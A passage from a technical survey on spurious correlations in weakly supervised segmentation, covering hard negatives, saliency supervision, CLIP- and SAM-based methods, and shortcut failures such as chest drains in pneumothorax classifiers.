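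Lee, Oh and colleagues say that this forces the network to drop features that trains and empty track share, but the formula doesn't quite guarantee it. Suppose the train and rails features are 0.5 and 0.3 in a train photograph, and average 0 and 0.8 for empty track. Moving away from that average raises the train feature and lowers the rails feature by equal amounts. But if the rails feature were 0.8 in both, it would cancel out of the distance, and the loss would only strengthen the train feature. That might still help, since a stronger response to the train makes the rails fall below the cut-off.

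The maps improved mainly by marking fewer wrong pixels, as one would hope. The share of marked pixels that were correct rose from 61.9% to 66.5%, while the share of object pixels found hardly changed (72.7% to 73.2%). The same addition raised the scores of AdvCAM's maps from 55.5 to 59.1, but those of SEAM's only from 54.8 to 55.9.

Only 20 hard negatives, one per class, raised the maps' average score over five runs from 49.8 to 51.8, although the result varied a lot with the choice of images. Training on 2,000 ordinary photographs and 100 hard negatives worked as well as training on all 10,582 ordinary photographs without hard negatives. These results fit Doran and Ray's argument that a single reliable photograph of empty track can rule out a whole family of wrong rules. The benefit was smaller after the later stages of training. Final segmentation scored 67.5 without hard negatives, 68.1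 with 20, 69.0 with 500 and 69.8 with all 5,190.

Lee, Oh and colleagues argue that outside data is necessary to separate trains from rails, at least when trains always appear on rails. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* claims to suppress the same bias without external supervision, but its dataset already included images without smoke, so the two positions may differ less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues complain that methods like W-OoD depend heavily on external data, which makes them hard to apply where classes are related in complicated ways.

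Their own tag-only method, SeCo, has a higher average than W-OoD on VOC (74.0 against 69.8), but W-OoD scores higher on trains (81.3 against 62.2). The hard negatives, which are photographs of empty track, account for about ten points of that lead, judging by the earlier comparison with AdvCAM.

Hard negatives can do little to separate a horse from its rider. W-OoD excludes every image that contains a VOC class, and people are a VOC class, so its negatives can't include a photograph of a lone rider. The method also needs the distractor to appear by itself somewhere in the image pool. It produced the drop on dining tables described earlier.

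### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the regions that stand out in an image without classifying them. For a photograph of a train, the map usually covers the train and leaves out the track, a distinction that image-level tags don't make. Lee, Lee and colleagues used saliency maps for this purpose in their 2021 method, Explicit Pseudo-pixel Supervision (EPS).

EPS adds a background class to the classifier, so VOC's twenty classes give 21 localisation maps. There is no tag for background, and the classification loss ignores it. Instead, EPS combines the maps into an estimate of what should be salient:

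$$\hat{M}_s = \tfrac12 M_{\text{fg}} + \tfrac12\,(1 - M_{\text{bg}})$$

$M_{\text{fg}}$ is the sum of the maps for the tagged classes, and $M_{\text{bg}}$ is the background map. The saliency loss is the average squared difference between this estimate and the map $M_s$ from an existing saliency model:

$$L_{\text{sal}} = \frac{1}{HW}\,\lVert M_s - \hat{M}_s\rVert^2$$

Training minimises the sum of this loss and the usual classification loss. On the rails, where the saliency map is 0, a train map value of 0.8 and a background map value of 0.3 give an estimate of 0.75 and a squared error of 0.56. If the train map falls to 0.1 and the background map rises to 0.9, the error drops to 0.01. On a carriage, where the saliency map is 1, the same loss pushes the train map up. The loss therefore counters both spill-over and partial coverage at once, which erasing and related methods can't do.

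The improvement on the difficult classes was large:

| Class and distractor | Confusion ratio, plain map | Confusion ratio, EPS | IoU, plain map | IoU, EPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, water | 0.74 | 0.10 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Train, railroad | 0.11 | 0.02 | 52.9 | 78.1 |
| Train, platform | 0.09 | 0.01 | 49.6 | 73.0 |

By the same rough calculation as for SEAM, EPS finds about 58% of boat pixels instead of 44%, and the water it marks as boat falls from 32% of the boat's area to about 6%. SGAN, an earlier method that also uses saliency maps, has the same confusion ratios as EPS but much lower IoUs (42.3, 48.8 and 36.3). So saliency seems to keep both methods from marking the distractor, while EPS covers more of the object because of how it uses saliency.

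Saliency models miss some objects. In one example from the EPS paper, the saliency map marks a train but not the small people beside it. If EPS treated every tagged class as foreground, it would train its "person" map to match a saliency map with no people in it. Lee, Lee and colleagues found that this especially hurt results for sofas, chairs and dining tables. EPS therefore counts a class as foreground only if at least about 40% of its map overlaps the salient area, and otherwise adds its map to the background. This raised the mIoU of the pseudo-masks from 66.5 to 69.4.

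This repair is sensible, but it mostly stops the saliency map from doing harm. Once the "person" map counts as background, the saliency loss no longer distinguishes the person from the scenery, so only the tag can. EPS also did less well on photographs with many small objects, which are common in COCO. Saliency maps have no classes, so they can't separate a rider from a horse if both stand out.

Using a saliency model may not count as weak supervision, because the default one, PFAN, learned from images in which people had outlined the salient objects. Those images came from a different collection and the outlines had no class names, but they were still pixel-level labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the practice is debatable and tested how much it mattered. With a saliency model trained without human outlines, final segmentation scored 68.8 on the VOC validation images, compared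 with 70.0 and 71.0 with two supervised saliency models. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 67.8 with supervised saliency.

So the hidden pixel labels add perhaps two points on average, and EPS doesn't collapse without them. But these averages cover all classes, and the labels may matter more for trains and boats.

### Generated and retrieved counterexamples

Finding images such as empty track by hand is slow when there are hundreds of classes. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automates the search for images that mislead vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Part of its pipeline generates images that make a model report an absent object, then looks for real photographs that resemble them. For 380 classes and three models, the pipeline found about 950,000 such photographs in more than 19,000 clusters. Further training on them made one of the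 models, PaliGemma, report absent objects less often. *DASH* applies W-OoD's idea on a far larger scale. Nobody can check that many images by hand, so the automatic checks have to be good, because a missed train would become a wrong negative label.

Another option is to generate the scene without the object. *Beyond Generation* (2023) used a text-to-image model to make backgrounds for pasted objects, with prompts that included "railway without train". *FodFoM* (2024) instead starts from a real photograph, detects the object and blurs its bounding box, provided the object covers less than a set share of the image, such as half. Blurring takes little compute but leaves a conspicuous patch, and a classifier might learn that blur means "no train" rather than anything about rails.

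Generators also add objects that nobody requested, which could bring an object's usual companions back into a scene meant to exclude them. When Gairola and colleagues built their artificial test scenes, they asked for minimal pictures and used several detectors to look for such additions. They kept only 44.6% of the rendered scenes, although they dropped some of the others just to keep groups the same size. A generator trained mostly on images of rails with trains may well draw a train on an "empty" railway, so training images need similar checks.

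Several methods keep the object and change what surrounds it. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a small detector to separate objects from backgrounds. For Waterbirds, they trained the detector on 287 images, each divided into a 16 by 16 grid with every square labeled as bird or background. Their method, AutoBackSwap, cuts out the birds, fills the holes left in the backgrounds and pastes each bird onto random backgrounds.

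AutoBackSwap's main advantage appears when the training set has no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background. With the 240 mismatched birds included, ordinary training got 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background, and a method that retrains the last layer on balanced data got 90.7%. Without them, these figures fell to 33.4% and 15.1%, while AutoBackSwap reached 92.2%. A competing method that had pixel outlines for every training image got 79.1%.

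This is consistent with the theory, because the grid labels supply the information that the exceptions would have provided. The quality of the filling hardly mattered, since using each image's average colour lowered the score by only about 2 points. The accuracy of the labels mattered more. Marking too many squares as bird did little harm, but marking too few did serious harm, perhaps because parts of the bird remained in the backgrounds. Marking too many squares might do more harm with trains, since the extra squares would often contain rails. Pasting objects from faulty pseudo-masks causes the same problem.

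*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also changes the background, using a generative model to repaint it four times for each training image. For Waterbirds, two of the prompts describe water and two describe land. The method needs an object mask to know what to repaint, so something else must find the object's edge first.

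Two other approaches use the classifier's own mistakes and don't need hand-drawn masks. In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) start with training images that the classifier gets wrong, such as a dog on a bed that it calls a cat. They keep the region responsible for the wrong answer, here the bed, and generate a new dog around it. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds and from 62.2% to 75.3% on a set of cats and dogs. But the method only works if the collection already has some dogs on beds, and they report that it helps less on large datasets.

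*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a loop that could work without such exceptions. A generator edits an image to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher, who can be a person or a program, judges whether the object itself has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training set with its original label. For example, if the classifier stopped answering "train" when the rails were removed, the image without rails would be added with the label "train". The extra information is the teacher's judgement, much as it was the annotator's judgement with the feature clusters.

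All of these experiments measured classification. Baker, Emigh and Brockmeier (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence*, used swapped backgrounds to learn outlines directly. They had sonar images of the seabed, some with an object and some without, and no other labels. Their network predicts a mask $M$, which they use to paste the object from image $X$ onto an empty background $R'$:

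$$\tilde{X} = M\circ X + (1-M)\circ R'$$

Training makes these composites statistically similar to real images of objects. A mask that covers everything would achieve this, because the composite would be the original image. To prevent this, the method sorts the backgrounds into clusters, such as sand and rock, pastes objects from sand images onto rock, and compares the results with real images of objects on rock. A mask that includes sand then makes the composite look different from the real images. A second loss, $\lVert M(R)\rVert^2$, penalises any mask on an empty image.

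The method assumes that objects can appear on any background. As Baker and colleagues point out, this is reasonable for man-made objects on the seabed, but it is much less reasonable for everyday photographs. Trains, for example, would violate the assumption. If every real train has rails under it, a train pasted into a field without rails looks less realistic than one pasted with them, so the first loss would favour masks that include the rails. Only the second loss would counteract this, and only if some of the empty images contained track.

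### Costs and gains compared

The gains below come from different tests and networks, so they don't rank the methods. Human effort excludes the tags themselves.

| Source | Information added | Human effort | Gain | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled feature clusters | Which groups of features belong to the object | Under six hours for 1,000 classes, repeated for each network | Speedboats from 42% to 80% correct; VOC test IoU up 14.2 for boats and 18.9 for trains | Clusters that mix object and distractor; missing parts of the object |
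| Hard negative images (W-OoD) | The distractor without the object | Checking enough images to keep 5,190, though 20 already help | Maps from 49.5 to 53.3 mIoU; final IoU for trains from 70.9 to 81.3 | Companions that are target classes; distractors never seen alone |
| Saliency maps (EPS) | Outlines of whatever stands out | None for the new collection, but pixel labels in the saliency model's training data | Map IoU from 33.1 to 55.0 for boats and from 52.9 to 78.1 for trains | Small or inconspicuous objects; companions that also stand out |
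| Swapped backgrounds (AutoBackSwap) | Rough object positions in a few images | Grid labels for 287 images | Worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 92.2% on Waterbirds without exceptions | Distractors that the cut-out includes; unrealistic scenes |
| Retrieved false alarms (DASH) | Real images in which a model reports an absent object | Little, since the search is automatic | Fewer false reports from PaliGemma after further training | Retrieved images that do contain the object |

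## Do models trained on images with captions avoid the problem?

Most of these remedies require extra work on a particular collection or model. Captions might make that work unnecessary. The web has hundreds of millions of captioned images, and a model trained on them may have learned what empty track looks like before anyone gives it image-level labels.

Like a tag, a caption such as "A steam train crosses a stone viaduct" describes the whole photograph and doesn't mark which pixels are the train. But captions name more things than tags do, can state how those things relate, and come from far more varied data. LAION-400M, a public collection taken from web pages, has 400 million captioned images, and some of them surely show disused railways or locomotives in museums.

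### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining, is the best-known model of this kind. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million pairs of images and texts. It has an image encoder $\phi$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder $\psi$, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and scores every image $x_i$ against every caption $t_j$, with $s_{ij} = \phi(x_i)^\top\psi(t_j)/T$, where $T$ sets the scale. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, give the loss in essentially this form:

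$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ln\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The first term is small when each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions, and the second is small when each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other images. To classify a new photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a train", and picks the class whose caption scores highest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

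Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a train, its caption, and three captions about a cat, a pizza and a beach. An encoder that responds only to rails might score the right caption 5 and the others 0, so the first term for this image is about 0.02. Replacing the pizza caption with "an overgrown railway line", which the encoder also scores 5 because of the rails, raises the term to 0.70. The new caption serves the same purpose as a hard negative image without anyone having to search for it, but only when it is in the same batch as the train photograph.

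Variety can therefore break a correlation if the companion often appears alone, under a caption that doesn't name the object. It helps much less with a leg in a stirrup, which hardly ever appears without a horse. Captions also contain errors that careful tags avoid. People write "train tracks" under pictures with no train, and they leave out most of what a picture shows, so a missing word is weak evidence that the thing is absent. Doran and Ray's guarantee relied on negative labels being certain, and captions don't provide that certainty.

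Large caption collections also contain less detail than their size suggests. *SuperCLIP* (2025) searched ten million captions from another web collection, DataComp-1B, for common pairs of words. Far fewer captions matched when they also had to include a detail, such as that the animal on a tree is playing or that the man with a tie is fixing it.

### Getting a map out of CLIP

CLIP scores whole images, so researchers need some way to turn its scores into a localisation map. One way is to take the score for "a photo of a train" and use gradients to trace which positions raised it. The other is to compare the features of each patch directly with those of the text. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DiCLIP*, use the second, which gives the map

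$$M = \text{Norm}\big(\cos(P, T)\big)$$

where $P$ holds the patch features, $T$ now stands for the text features of the classes, and Norm rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

Text prompts also let a person name the distractor, such as "a photo of a railroad" for trains. According to Zhang and Zhang, a 2022 method called CLIMS trains its maps on the target class and its usual backgrounds together, so that training can discourage a train map from covering railroad. This takes one phrase per distractor, which is less work than sorting feature clusters or checking thousands of photographs. The person has to know that rails accompany trains, but doesn't have to show the model what rails look like, because CLIP already links the word "railroad" to their appearance.

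That notion might itself include trains, since many pictures captioned "railroad" show one. Someone also has to think of the distractor. SemPLeS, a later method, learns its background prompts instead of using hand-written ones, which is useful because the maps are very sensitive to wording. Zhang and Zhang add that unadapted CLIP may do poorly on medical and satellite images because its training data included too few suitable image-text pairs.

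### DiCLIP and the rails

Comparing patches with text works very badly on its own. Yang, Song and colleagues got an mIoU of 12.1 on VOC this way. They attribute this to CLIP's attention weights, which determine how much information each patch takes from the others. The weights are spread so evenly that patches of train and sky end up with similar features. CLIP's loss scores only the whole image, so training does little to keep these features distinct.

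DiCLIP uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to improve CLIP's attention. It passes the photograph through the generator, sorts the resulting attention maps into nine groups, and strengthens the links between patches in the same group. It then adds the result to CLIP's attention in the last three layers. With this change, the segmentation score reaches 72.2.

The second part of the design is a store of examples. The generator draws 50 pictures of each class, each meant to show only that class, and from these DiCLIP keeps a few representative features of the objects and of the backgrounds. It can compare a patch with these examples as well as with the class name. The store raises the score to 74.4, a small trained layer raises it to 77.1, and sharpening the edges raises it to 78.8. The same kind of CLIP network trained on full masks scores 81.6, which is 2.8 points higher. The equivalent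 gap for SeCo, the tag-only method from 2024, was 8.3 points.

Captions don't fully explain this, because CLIP seems to be good at naming the things in an image but bad at separating them. On the training images, maps made with CLIP's own attention scored 12.9, maps made with the generator's attention in its place scored 71.4, and the sum of the two scored 72.0. *CorrCLIPv2* (2026) also reports that, for segmentation with CLIP in general, methods that only rearrange its internal attention do much worse than those that use another vision model as well.

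For the rails, though, naming may be what matters. Yang, Song and colleagues split VOC's validation photographs into those with one class and those with several, and computed each class's confusion ratio, counting all false positives. WeCLIP, an earlier method, also uses CLIP but not the image generator.

| | SeCo (tags only) | WeCLIP | DiCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, one class in image | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
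| All classes, several in image | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Train, one class in image | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Train, several in image | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Horse, one class in image | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Horse, several in image | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Yang, Song and colleagues emphasise that DiCLIP's average barely changes when other classes are present. This is less informative than it sounds, because rails are not one of the classes, so a photograph of a train on rails counts as having only one class.

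The train results are more useful. On single-class photographs, the train ratios were between 0.48 and 0.62 for the five tag-only methods in the full comparison, and between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three that used CLIP. One of those three, WeCLIP, doesn't use generated pictures, so DiCLIP's generated pictures can't be the main reason for the lower ratios. The most likely explanation is that CLIP learned the difference between a train and a railway from captions.

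For horses, however, DiCLIP's ratio is eight times as high when other classes are present, and SeCo, which was trained without captions, does better than either CLIP method. The other class in these photographs is presumably often a person riding the horse. Captions seem to help a great deal with a distractor that often appears alone in web images, but not much when one object sits on top of another.

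### Common things in unusual company

Qu and Xie measured how much CLIP's accuracy depends on which things usually appear together. They used versions trained on LAION-400M, whose captions are public, and counted how often each pair of 21,718 common words appeared in the same caption. For each pair they computed pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm in the numerator of the NPMI formula above. They then chose 200,000 pairs, each an ImageNet class and another thing. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, an image generator drew it, and CLIP had to name the ImageNet class.

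Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, a relative drop of 30%. Qu and Xie also report a correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy. That must describe averages over groups of images, since CLIP's answer for any single image is either right or wrong. The 14-point gap is a better guide to the size of the effect. It was only slightly smaller for the largest of four models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

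The generator may draw rare pairs, such as a rifle with a blueberry muffin on it, less well than common ones. A second experiment partly addresses this concern. Qu and Xie pasted a picture of another object, at most a tenth of the image's size, at a random place in real ImageNet photographs. The gap between unusual and usual companions was still 10 points. Every photograph had something pasted into it, so pasting alone can't explain the gap.

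Further training on edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new photographs edited in the same way, but barely changed it on the generated scenes. Gairola and colleagues found a similar limit with their pasted objects. Both results suggest that a model can learn to handle pasted objects specifically.

CLIP can apparently still recognize a familiar object in a new combination, even if it does so less accurately. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on images whose objects had never appeared together in the pretraining data, and found that the frequency of the individual objects predicted its performance.

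Qu and Xie cite a 2024 study by Wang, Lin and colleagues, *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, which found that CLIP still relied on whether an animal appeared in a likely or an unlikely environment.

### Reporting things that are not there

Models that describe pictures can also mention an object because things that usually appear with it are present. Rohrbach and colleagues studied this in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) by checking generated captions for objects that weren't in the picture. POPE, a test from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. Its hardest version asks about absent objects that often appear with the ones shown, such as a fork when the picture has only a knife and a plate.

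*CFCamo* (2026) describes two newer tests that edit the image itself. BEAF compares a model's answers before and after an object is removed, and HalluSegBench replaces one object with another and checks for false outlines.

Qu and Xie connect such errors to the captions CLIP was trained on. They tested LLaVA-1.5, which feeds the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model, with an encoder trained on LAION-400M. On open-ended questions about photographs, the model was 15 points less accurate when the words in the question and answer rarely occur together in the captions. On yes-or-no questions where the correct answer was "yes", it answered "yes" more often when the words in the question usually occur together ($r = 0.77$).

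They take this to mean that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows. That is plausible, but these questions can't establish it, because "yes" was always the right answer. Testing it would require the same analysis on questions whose answer is "no".

Augustin and colleagues found many false reports, but they were searching for failures, so their total isn't an error rate.

A labelling experiment gives some idea of how a more recent model performs in ordinary use. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open vision-language model, which classes were present in each training image. They then trained a segmentation system on its answers and, separately, on human tags.

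| Test images | mIoU with the model's tags | mIoU with human tags |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, everyday scenes | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| Cityscapes, streets | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| iSAID, aerial photographs | 57.4 | 61.4 |

Using the model's tags lowered the score by 2 to 6 points. Missed objects and invented ones both contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. However, the researchers told the model that a runway alone does not indicate a plane in aerial photographs, which suggests they were worried it would infer objects from context.

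### Outlines without names

CLIP is weak at finding where objects end, but some models now learn this from large collections of outlines. Meta trained the Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, on about a billion masks. A user clicks on a point or draws a box, and SAM outlines whatever is there without naming it. SAM 2 extended this to video.

SAM doesn't label its outlines, so another method is still needed to identify the train. In one common approach, which Zhang and Zhang describe, SAM outlines the regions of a photograph, and each region gets the label that covers most of it in an existing pseudo-mask. The first map therefore still determines which region is labeled as the train.

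Suppose SAM correctly outlines a train of 1,000 pixels and a stretch of track of 600, and each region takes the label that most of its pixels have in the pseudo-mask. If the pseudo-mask marks 600 pixels of the train and 250 of the track as "train", both regions get the right label, and the IoU for the train rises from 0.48 to 1. If it marks 450 pixels of the track instead, the entire track becomes "train". The IoU still rises, from 0.41 to 0.63, because the train is now complete, but the number of mislabelled track pixels grows from 450 to 600, and they now have a neat edge. According to Zhang and Zhang, SAM also tends to split a bicycle into its parts, which then need to get the same label.

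A caption-trained model can label the regions instead. *Vision-Language-Guided Pseudo-Labels for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation for Waste Sorting* (2026) does this for images of waste. SAM proposes regions, a model related to CLIP compares each one with prompts such as "a photo of a [class name]", and a filter drops the uncertain matches. In an image of a train, this would at least make the track a separate region. The filter would then have to reject that region, since VOC has no "railroad" class.

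Pipelines that combine CLIP and SAM do well on VOC. Zhu and colleagues list one from 2024 at 82.6, above DiCLIP's 78.8, although it used a larger segmentation network.

### Outlines from a phrase

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) does the naming and the outlining together. The model was trained to take a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and outline everything in the image that matches. The higher-quality part of its training data has 5.2 million images, 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. During training, the word "train" comes with the outline of a train, so a prediction that includes the rails directly raises the loss.

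Context still has a role in SAM 3, and its designers gave it one on purpose. One part of the network looks at the whole image and estimates whether the phrase applies to anything in it. Other parts each propose a region $q$ and estimate whether it matches, assuming that something does. The final score is the product:

$$\text{score}(q) = p(\text{present}) \times p(q \text{ matches} \mid \text{present})$$

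This gives some protection against detecting a train on empty track. If the rails raise the presence score for "train" to 0.8 but no region has a match score above 0.1, the product is at most 0.08. Missing a real train is an easier mistake to make. A train in a place where the model doesn't expect one might have a presence score of 0.3 and a match score of 0.95. The product is 0.29, so a cut-off of 0.5 rejects the train even though the model had found it. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports this kind of failure for camouflaged objects, which SAM 3 can locate in one of its internal maps while the presence score suppresses the detection.

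Because masks didn't teach SAM 3 when a phrase doesn't apply to an image, Carion and colleagues added hard negative phrases, which name things that aren't in the image but that an earlier version of the model was likely to find there. They measured recognition with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the model is always right about whether a thing is present and about 0 if it guesses.

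| Hard negative phrases per image | Recognising whether the thing is present | Outlining things that are present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

Recognition improved by more than half, while the outlines hardly changed. Even a model trained on millions of masks needed examples explicitly labelled as not containing the object, much as a classifier trained on tags needs photographs of empty track. The version trained for longer scored 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people.

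On VOC, this is enough to beat every model trained on tags in the usual way. Zhu and colleagues gave SAM 3 only the class names and got an mIoU of 83.5, higher than that of the CLIP network trained on full VOC masks. They then added a small set of parameters, trained these on the tags of 1,464 photographs, and reached 89.5. The tags only adjusted which names the model applied, and its outlines came from other people's masks, so it would be misleading to count this as a success for tags alone.

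Most of the remaining errors are naming errors. Zhu and colleagues found that mIoU on ADE20K rose by 47.2 points when they kept SAM 3's regions and gave each its correct label, but fell when they supplied perfect regions and kept SAM 3's class scores. In one photograph, the model outlined a cushion almost perfectly but labeled it a pillow.

The first of those corrections also relabelled regions that lay mostly on background, so a separate patch of track called "train" would have counted as a naming error too. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often that happens. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tests more directly whether surroundings mislead a segmentation model. For instance, it moves a skateboarder into the snow, then prompts the model both with the true description and with a false one that fits the snow.

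## Does the same failure appear beyond tagged photographs?

Hospital X-ray archives resemble collections of tagged photographs in that a label such as "pneumothorax" applies to the whole image, even though the evidence for it may be a faint line near the edge of one lung. Classifiers trained on these labels can rely on things that accompany a disease, much as a train classifier can rely on rails, and the resulting errors can affect the patients who most need a correct answer.

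### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, but radiologists often miss a small untreated pneumothorax.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The researchers then recorded which test X-rays showed a drain, and found one in 80% of those with a pneumothorax.

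The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. With the cut-off set so that it classified half of the X-rays without a pneumothorax as negative, it missed 1% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 15% of those without.

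Like rails, a chest drain is large, easy to see and often present alongside something harder to recognise, and the label doesn't distinguish the two. But a drain is there because a doctor has already found the pneumothorax. The classifier therefore works best on patients who are already being treated and are at little risk, and less well on those with an untreated pneumothorax, which can kill. In an emergency department, where most patients haven't been treated yet, the 15% is a better guide than the 6% average over the whole test set.

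The gap alone doesn't prove that the classifier uses drains, because untreated cases may be harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this could exaggerate the difference. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence from CheXpert, another public collection, where drains are not equally common among men and women. Pneumothorax detection differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the data for drains (p > 0.1). This supports their conclusion that drains cause a large part of the gap between the sexes, although a non-significant result doesn't rule out a remaining difference.

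Some of the labels probably make the problem worse. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), ChestX-ray14 includes positive labels on images taken after treatment. If the air is gone, the drain may be the only visible evidence for the label, just as rails may be the only evidence for a train behind a wall. The paper therefore repeated its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

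A better-trained system can apparently avoid the gap. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial model that detects up to 124 findings. It had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and was not meaningfully worse in any subgroup, including those based on whether a drain was present. If drains are among the 124 findings, the model had a separate label for the distractor, the kind of information that helped separate skis from people.

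Such subgroups are hard to find when nobody has recorded them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping the pneumothorax images automatically by the classifier's internal features. In one pair of groups, drains appeared in 17% of images in the group with more errors and 84% in the group with fewer. The same technique failed to isolate the problem cases in a set of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that a network's features may not reveal irrelevant variation, because training encourages the network to ignore it. This objection to the technique seems weaker for shortcuts, because a network that relies on drains has to represent them.

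### Hospital signals

The distractor can also be something no one would think to outline. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana for an outside test. Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The Mount Sinai patients were probably sicker, but the labelling there was also broader, since it counted reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

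A classifier trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It also did worse on each hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The combined figure was higher because the classifier could gain by recognising the hospital. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the other X-rays. A rule that ignores the lungs and always ranks Mount Sinai above the NIH therefore has an AUC of

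$$\frac{1 + 0.92 - 0.20}{2} = 0.86$$

which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured for this rule.

They then tested the explanation by changing only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each version of the data had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In the table, the "hospital alone" column is calculated from the pneumonia rates at each hospital, and the last two columns give the classifiers' measured AUCs.

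| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Classifier, same two hospitals | Classifier, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the classifiers' scores rose on the hospitals they had been trained on and seemed to fall in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for its highest and lowest scores overlap.

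A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the test X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right were especially informative, but cropping them out wouldn't have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into a 7 by 7 grid, an average of 36 of the 49 positions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence. A method can push the localisation map off rails because they occupy a particular area, but a signal spread over most of the image, perhaps from the scanner or the file compression, leaves no particular area to avoid.

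Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the signal either. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

Testing at an outside hospital can expose this kind of shortcut, but it may miss a classifier's reliance on chest drains. Zech and colleagues point out that such a classifier could perform well elsewhere, because other hospitals also treat pneumothorax with drains. It would fail only on untreated patients. The test data therefore have to match the intended use.

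Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes how models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays could also exploit confounding factors. One newer method it covers adds records of where radiologists looked. These records supply some of the location information that the label lacks, much as saliency maps do for photographs.

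### Organs that share a scan

The problem takes a different form in abdominal scans, where the objects that appear together are themselves target classes. *C-CAM* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2022) used magnetic resonance images from the CHAOS collection, with labels that gave only which of four organs each image showed. It reports that plain class activation maps could not distinguish the left kidney from the right, because the two always appear together.

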